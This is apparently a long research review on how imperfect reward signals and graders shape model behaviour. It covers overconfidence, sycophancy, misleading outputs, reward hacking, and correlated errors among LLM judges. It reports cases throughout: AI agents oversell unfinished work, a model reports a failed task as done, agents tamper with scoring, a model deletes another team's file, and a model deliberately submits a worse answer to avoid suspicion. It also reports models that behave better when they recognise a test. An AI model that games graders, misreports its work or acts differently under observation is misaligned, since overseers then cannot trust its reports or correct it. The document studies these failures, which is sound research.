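Raters are less clearly wrong to prefer unhedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer exam questions and express their certainty, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. If the preference datasets are similar, a rater who avoids hedges will often pick the better answer. The harm comes when the reward model penalizes the hedge itself, because the policy can then remove the hedge without improving the answer. An answer checker discourages "I don't know" by giving it the same zero as a wrong guess.

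Reward models seem to favor confidence when a reply states it as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from a standard test set for reward models and compared copies of each that differed only in a stated confidence score from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) to the one with low confidence (0 to 3), even when the reply was bad.

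Raters probably did not teach the reward models this preference directly, since preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores. The reward models seem to have introduced the error by applying what they learned from ordinary wording to text that raters rarely judged.

The error also appeared in models that Leng and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training against a reward model. The models' accuracy generally rose, but their stated confidence matched it less well than before.

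One of two repairs that Leng and colleagues tried trains the reward model to score high confidence higher on replies that people chose and low confidence higher on replies that people rejected. For one model, this reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with ordinary training.

The other repair removes the confidence score from the reply before the reward model grades it, then adjusts the reward:

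$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the reward without the confidence score, *r̄* is a running average of recent rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply scores one point below this average, a confidence of 0.9 lowers its reward by another 0.8 points, and a confidence of 0.1 raises it by 0.8. The policy now earns more reward by stating low confidence in a weak answer.

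Both repairs improved the match between confidence and accuracy. But they rely on people's choices or the reward model's score rather than checking whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer that persuades the grader will still get a higher reward if it is stated with certainty.

GPT-4o, a model that the public used, also showed a gap between wording and certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) examined its explanations of whether political statements were true. How assertive the explanations sounded had little to do with how certain the model was by an internal measure. The study did not test whether human feedback caused this, and Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence on that question. They found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, wrote more assertively than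 Cohere's Command at the same level of quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Training against a hurried rater

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people become worse at spotting a policy's errors after it has trained on human approval, which none of the studies above did. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they had people check outputs from before and after training.

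The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model received a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to solve a problem in Python. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

For each task, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate good solutions and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

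- A reward model for the reading task imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments. These people had judged without a time limit in an earlier study.
- A general reward model, also for the reading task, imitated the choices of visitors to ChatBotArena, a website where people compare replies from two models.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

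The last reward was a program that Wen and colleagues designed to imitate people, because they didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for code. In a pilot study, human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore used the two tests that the starting model's programs passed most often. Verdicts from these tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

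After training, the researchers had people evaluate outputs for 250 questions from each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which outputs came from the trained model.

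| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely improved. In one reading condition, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with roughly 50% expected from guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase there.

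Depending on the condition, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes for reading-comprehension questions with both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

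The evaluators' comments help explain why they were fooled. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model invented quotations with precise statistics, or selected real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error.

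The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The evaluators found them hard to follow and relied on tests instead. The programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even when they were badly wrong. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full test suite. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

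The programs also had fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for, such as reading past the end of a list. That is an improvement in itself, but it left evaluators with fewer clues that the rest of the program was wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, to see whether reinforcement learning alone would have the same effect. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted more wrong outputs, but the increase was much smaller than with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators' confidence better predicted whether they were right than it had before training.

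This comparison suggests that the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning in general, led the models to produce convincing errors. It does not mean that the models intended to mislead anyone.

The researchers tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance with the models from this study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets such a result as the probe failing to transfer from one situation to another. The model may still represent the difference between correct and incorrect work in some other way.

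### The dispute over the reading task

The reading result has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the passage. They could therefore judge whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true.

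The policy didn't see enough of the passage either, because the code shortened each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and about 88% did not. A policy trained on such passages can learn to argue well for a guess, but in most cases it can't learn to find the right answer.

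Repeating the training with the original setup and the general reward model raised the reward and slightly lowered accuracy, as in the original study. But the policy also learned to answer about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

The researchers then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could read longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy now rose from below 50% to about 70%, and the reward rose with it.

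Because they had changed several things at once, they ran another experiment that kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full passage again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text explains why the policy didn't improve, but not why it got worse in the original setup. The new prompts may have helped prevent that decline, because they describe a check that marks which quotations appear word for word in the passage. Invented evidence would be less useful against a grader with that information.

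In a reply published with the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They add that many developers outside the leading companies also have to shorten texts during training. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this design, and point out that the judges in an earlier study it was meant to follow had other help, including a tool for verifying quotations.

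The critics have the stronger argument about what the reading experiment can show. Neither the policy nor the reward model could see the source text. The paper presents this setup as ordinary practice, but a developer who noticed the problem would normally fix it. The large increases in accepted errors are therefore weak evidence of how often standard training with human feedback makes a model more misleading.

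The critique doesn't invalidate the measurements on people, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Unlike the reward model, the evaluators in that study could consult the whole passage, yet they still accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers. If a policy trains against a grader that can't check its claims, the policy's errors can also convince people who could check them but have little time. Raters who judge a long report in a few minutes may not have much more information than that reward model had.

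The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's limit, and its programs could have at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the policy was trained on two simple tests rather than on people's ratings. It shows that training on the checks a hurried programmer would make can produce faulty programs that such a programmer would accept.

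### Agreement with the user

A reply can also win a rater's approval by agreeing with what the user already believes, an error researchers call sycophancy. It is useful to study because its trigger is in the prompt. The same model can support opposite claims for different users, so a developer can't remove the bias just by balancing the opinions in the training data.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer replies that agree with a user's false belief. Agreement can seem more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief. A rater may also hold the same belief and mistake the correction for an error. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of preference data in which replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred, even after the researchers had accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

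Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models learn this preference. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and several public reward models scored them all.

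The reward models gave the correction a higher average score than the agreeing replies on most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. The result was similar across reward models and sets of questions.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predict what happens when a developer selects for reward. They drew several replies from a policy and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average score, drawing more replies made the selected one more likely to agree with the user's mistake. On the other prompts, drawing more replies made the selected one more likely to correct it. A policy trained with PPO also agreed with mistakes more often overall than it had before that training.

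Whether human feedback pushes a model towards agreement on a given question depends on which kind of reply scores higher, and an average can hide part of the problem. Suppose a policy can write ten replies that accept a false belief. Against the same correction, nine of them win 60% of comparisons, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1%. The nine each score about 0.4 points above the correction, and the tenth scores about 4.6 points below it, so agreement scores slightly worse than correction on average. But if the policy starts out agreeing 20% of the time, the formula for the trained policy gives 25% agreement at β = 1 and 53% at β = 4, because training drops the absurd reply and keeps the nine that people mildly prefer.

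Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for each reply that agrees with a false belief in the prompt. In the lightning example, the penalty would be 0.5 points, equal to the advantage that the raters' preference gave to agreement. The policy's rate of agreement would then stay at 20%.

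The calculation is simple, but using it requires a detector that recognizes both the false belief and the reply's agreement with it. People often only imply their views, and a reply can support a view by leaving out the evidence against it. The detector would also become part of the grader, so the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of this error in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

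OpenAI traced the problem to its reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to replies. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A thumbs-down often identifies a bad reply, so the new signal contained useful information, but it also measured how people felt right after reading, before they could know whether the advice was good.

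The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes interacted to produce the sycophancy, and that ChatGPT's new memory feature made it stronger. The case therefore shows that user approval can push a deployed model towards sycophancy, but not how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's usual evaluations before the release showed no warning signs, and none tested specifically for sycophancy. Some testers felt the model seemed slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, their instructions focused on tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because users in a trial had responded well to the new model.

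That trial was a poor check on this error because both the trial and the new reward signal measured whether people liked the replies. A model that has learned to please people should do well on both, whether or not its replies are good for them.

ChatGPT's users also differ from paid raters in that they rate replies to their own messages, so a person who mentions a false belief also decides whether to give the correction a thumbs-down. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic than ratings from independent people would, because the rater and the user always share the same misconceptions. They have not tested this, but a developer could do so by showing the same pairs of replies to the users who asked the questions and to raters who did not.

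## What the errors of deployed models suggest about their graders

OpenAI could trace GPT-4o's flattery to new reward signals because it had added them itself. People outside a company usually have to use a released model's errors to infer how it was graded during training. That is harder because different graders can lead to the same error, and some errors may not come from a grader's mistake.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

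In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay on "apparent-success-seeking", Ryan Greenblatt tried to work backwards from models' errors to their graders. He often ran Claude models alone as agents for long periods on large, loosely specified tasks.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which functions can wait without blocking one another, and to let users interrupt the program. The model wrote asynchronous copies of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model didn't add a way to interrupt the program, and it tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

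Other omissions were simpler. One model ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail, and reported that the task was done. Another merged several solutions to an optimization task without mentioning that one got its high score by cheating, though it disclosed the cheating immediately when asked. On big tasks, Opus 4.5 tended to skip the difficult parts, especially where the omission was hard to notice, and then list everything it had done, sometimes with checkmarks.

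These write-ups also convinced AI reviewers, which sometimes accepted cheating even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind to look for. Runs in which the model cheated and overstated its results accomplished less than honest runs but looked better.

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is the way developers grade work that is hard to check. Suppose a grader reads the final report on a ten-part project. A model may lose points if it attempts the hardest part and visibly fails, but keep them if it skips that part without mentioning it. Training would then reinforce the omission. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, because they seldom penalized errors.

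Two observations support this explanation. The problems mostly appeared on work that programs can't easily check. Some users also told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent Codex oversells its work less but is less competent at loosely specified tasks. He speculates that Anthropic trained its models more on tasks that are hard to grade, which would make them better at such work and more inclined to oversell it.

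He describes his explanations as guesses, doesn't know how much of the problem would remain if developers graded perfectly, and allows that some of it may come from habits learned on other tasks. His hard-to-check tasks were also often the most difficult ones, which weakens his evidence because a model that fails more often has more failures to hide. To separate the two causes, someone would have to compare equally difficult tasks that differ only in how easily a program can check them.

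### Other explanations for the same behavior

Almost any of the graders described so far would have rewarded the unfinished conversion. The old tests passed, a language-model judge could have accepted the report without checking it, and a person with only a few minutes might have done the same. Developers combine such graders and seldom disclose the mix, so an outsider can't tell which one, if any, rewarded this kind of work.

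A model may also stop early for reasons that have little to do with how a grader judges quality. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Training may have penalized length or automatically failed runs that exceeded the limit. Opus 4.6 has a context window five times as large and stopped later, often after 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Such limits could explain why a model stops early, but not why it fails to mention the work it left unfinished.

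Models can also carry habits from the tasks where they learned them to very different ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training that taught models to cheat openly increased misconduct on prompts unlike those where they had learned to cheat. Developers can partly prevent this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedient. An Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A model's misleading research report could therefore result from a badly written software test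 used in its training.

Some cheating spreads after training, as models work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem, without seeing any teammates' work, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat before. Training may well explain the initial 33%, but most of the rise to 94% came from the example the agents had just seen.

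### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around some of these difficulties with an experiment. They tested whether a model acts on what it thinks a grader rewards, even when its developer wants something else. Normally nobody can tell, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

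The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

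Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe it or might realize it was being tested. Describing only the grader's preference would have made the result ambiguous, because a model that learns what the grader likes may assume users like it too.

The researchers measured how often each copy showed a given behavior and compared the rates as log-odds:

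$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

Here *R*₁ is the rate when the grader supposedly favors the behavior and the other party opposes it, and *R*₂ is the rate when their preferences are reversed. A positive Δ means the model's behavior follows the grader's supposed preference over the other party's. Log-odds make rare and common behaviors comparable.

The method was applied to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

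| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. But learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise in most cases. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same widening gap.

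The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, to test whether the result was specific to honesty. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the models' preference for one over the other changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

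The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and training may not have fully overcome it.

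These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader. They are weaker evidence about the o3 that the public used, since the checkpoints came from a run without safety training. We also can't tell from them which of the real graders caused the change.

These results make it harder to infer a grader's mistakes from a model's errors. No real grader had the preferences described in the invented documents, yet the late checkpoint acted on them. If a released model behaves the same way, its errors may come from false information it learned about what graders reward, and a developer could search the real graders for a corresponding flaw without finding one.

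Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen this attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of two open models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. With gpt-oss-120b, switching the documents shifted the model's choice between two ways of building a list toward the one the grader favored, by 33 percentage points before that training and by 86 points after it. With Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

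### Cheating rates in late 2026

Models have changed since Greenblatt wrote, and at least some of the visible cheating has become less common. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

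| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training capable agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 and found no clear relationship between cheating and capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that training techniques make a substantial difference. But neither source shows whether the models that cheated less had better graders, more training against cheating, or both.

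It is also hard to measure how fast the rates are falling. All five models in AISI's tests tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1% (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). That rate isn't comparable with Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra because the tasks were different. Not every kind of misconduct has declined with each new model. In September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that this model took unauthorized actions more often than two of its predecessors.

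Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra he was evaluating its ability to play chess and gave it access to a chess engine. The model used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that referred to the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five games. The model may have thought the engine was allowed in the first version, in which case the instructions were partly at fault.

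### Fewer shortcuts, but misleading descriptions

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, looked more closely at what one of the better-behaved models reports about its work. The test, from November 2026, places agents in environments with a planted shortcut and counts how often they take it. Fable 5.2 almost never did so in most environments, and its average was about 10%. The next best model, Opus 5.5, averaged about 30%. Gray Swan gave both models the same rate, which suggests how much such rankings depend on the scenarios.

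At first, peralice suspected that the graders had wrongly flagged the few cases of cheating, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded legitimate. But the numbers Fable 5.2 claimed to use were slightly different from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solution did.

Fable 5.2 also cheated less when told it was being tested. In an environment where it took the shortcut in 34% of runs, adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. On a separate programming task, Fable 5.2 exploited a real flaw in the grading. The tentative conclusion was that it overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has mainly improved at avoiding recognizable traps.

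This work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, other evidence makes the concern about recognizable traps plausible. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it represented the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic didn't report whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, so outsiders can't correct the published results for it.

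In the Fable 5.2 test, the false descriptions appeared in runs that also involved cheating, and nobody counted how often older models gave such descriptions. The test therefore isn't evidence that misleading reports have replaced visible cheating.

Misleading reports could also seem more common only because other errors have become rarer. Suppose an agent takes a visible shortcut in 20 of 100 runs and writes a misleading report in 5 others. If its developer trains away 18 of the shortcuts, misleading reports go from 5 of 25 errors to 5 of 7.

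User complaints can't settle the question either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. But people complain about errors they notice, so the collection misses cases where an agent's misleading report fooled the user.

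Visible cheating has probably declined in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, at least on tests, but the trend in misleading reports is unknown. Models still produce plenty of inadequate work that they could oversell. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

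In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He was more confident that models would stop abandoning tasks early than that they would stop overselling their work. He expected similar problems to persist on work so hard to check that experts disagree about it.

### How much intent the errors show

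Tampering with a test or searching for its answers takes several deliberate-looking steps, and Baker and colleagues observed that a model sometimes writes down its plan. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos that is hard to describe as mere habit. The model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

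A model's intent can be just as visible when the grader is wrong. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task on which Fable 5.2 identified the published answer as incorrect but suspected that the answer key would reward it. The model reasoned that training would penalize the honest answer relative to the expected one.

However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it is targeting its grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they took some of those actions without writing about the grader. Anthropic also found internal signs of reasoning about grading in Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned it.

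A misleading report is more ambiguous. Greenblatt's models usually admitted an omission as soon as he asked, which suggests that they had the information when they wrote the report. But he hadn't seen them tell a direct lie that was clearly intentional. By contrast, most of the models in AISI's tests wouldn't admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

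Even a false denial may not be a lie in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a model that talks to users doesn't control the part that does the work, and may have little information about it. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on reassurances he probably believed while his government prepared to invade. His argument is an interpretation based on his use of two models from August 2026, not an experimental result, but it would explain how a model can apologize sincerely for something and then do it again.

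A language model can develop a confident tone without planning to, because a reward model that penalizes hedges is enough to produce one. The persuasive wrong answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues needn't have involved a plan either.

The errors that show the most intent are also the easiest to trace to a grader. If a model writes out a plan to get past a particular test, the plan shows which grader the model is trying to satisfy. To find the source of a confident tone, a developer would have to train copies of the same model against different graders and compare how they write, because the tone alone doesn't show which grader rewarded it.

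## Whether a second grader catches what the first missed

A developer who can't tell which grader rewarded an error can still add another grader and hope that it rejects the error. Whether that works depends on how often the two graders make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose two graders each accept 20% of wrong outputs, and an output earns a reward only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of wrong outputs get through (20% of 20%). If their mistakes are identical, the second grader changes nothing and 20% still get through.

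Most pairs of graders fall somewhere in between. If each accepts a share *a* of wrong outputs, and φ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is

$$a^2 + \varphi\,a(1-a)$$

At a correlation of 0.4, about 10% of wrong outputs get past both graders. The second grader stops half of the errors that the first accepts, whereas an independent grader would stop four fifths.

Two graders also reject more correct work than one. If each rejects 10% of correct outputs and their errors are independent, only 81% pass both. The index J still rises, from 0.70 for one grader to 0.77 for two. The developer could instead reward any output that at least one grader accepts. Then 99% of correct outputs pass, but so do 36% of wrong ones, and J falls to 0.63.

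Rewarding an answer that either grader accepts makes more sense when the first grader seldom accepts wrong answers but often rejects correct ones, as mathematical answer checkers do. Gupta and Joshi report that adding a model as a second grader after a rule-based checker raised a policy's score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. However, wrong answers that the model accepts also earn rewards.

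These percentages describe a policy before training, and even 4% can grow if the wrong outputs share a feature that the policy can reproduce.

### Patches that pass tests but not review

For software, a project's maintainers are an obvious choice of second grader. In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with test results on SWE-bench Verified.

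Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They decided whether they would merge it into the project or ask for changes.

Whether to accept a patch is partly a matter of taste. To measure this, METR mixed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged in with the models' patches, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the test scores and the maintainers' lower scores from 35 percentage points to about 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

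The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: they didn't solve the problem, they broke other code, or their code quality was poor. More thorough tests could catch the first two, but ordinary tests don't check whether code is verbose or ignores a project's conventions. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of the passing patches malfunction. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that fewer patches failed the tests and more failed only on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards.

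All five models are now more than a year old. The oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from mid-2024, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The study is good evidence that maintainers notice faults that tests miss, but it doesn't show how many such faults current models leave behind.

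Maintainers are also expensive graders, and they often reject acceptable patches, as the 68% figure shows. If a training reward required their approval, those patches would earn nothing.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Language-model judges are cheaper than maintainers, and developers often combine several from different companies, hoping the judges' errors will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much such a panel adds.

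Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where *k* is the number of judges:

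$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

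Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for two models from the same company. The pair with the most similar mistakes was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation. Established voting methods that give more weight to reliable judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. On another test, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, the panel was again equivalent to about two independent votes.

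By the same formula, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth four to six votes. This comparison favors people, because their majority defines the right answer. The models also chose "contradiction" too often, which accounted for about half of the errors on pairs that all nine models got wrong, so they may share an understanding of that label that differs from the crowd's. These are simple classification tasks, and Kohli didn't train a policy against the panel. Still, a high correlation would help explain why the policies in the Meta and Yale experiment also fooled judges they had never trained against.

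### What sways both people and judges

Adding human raters to a language-model judge helps most where their biases differ. Invented references and elaborate formatting can influence both, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). A policy that learns to add fake sources could therefore raise its scores from both the judge and a hurried rater.

Human and model judges differ more in how they treat hedges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which language models, unlike people, penalized expressions of uncertainty. But in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, people chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones, so human raters may have some of this bias too. A language-model judge is unlikely to correct it and could make it worse.

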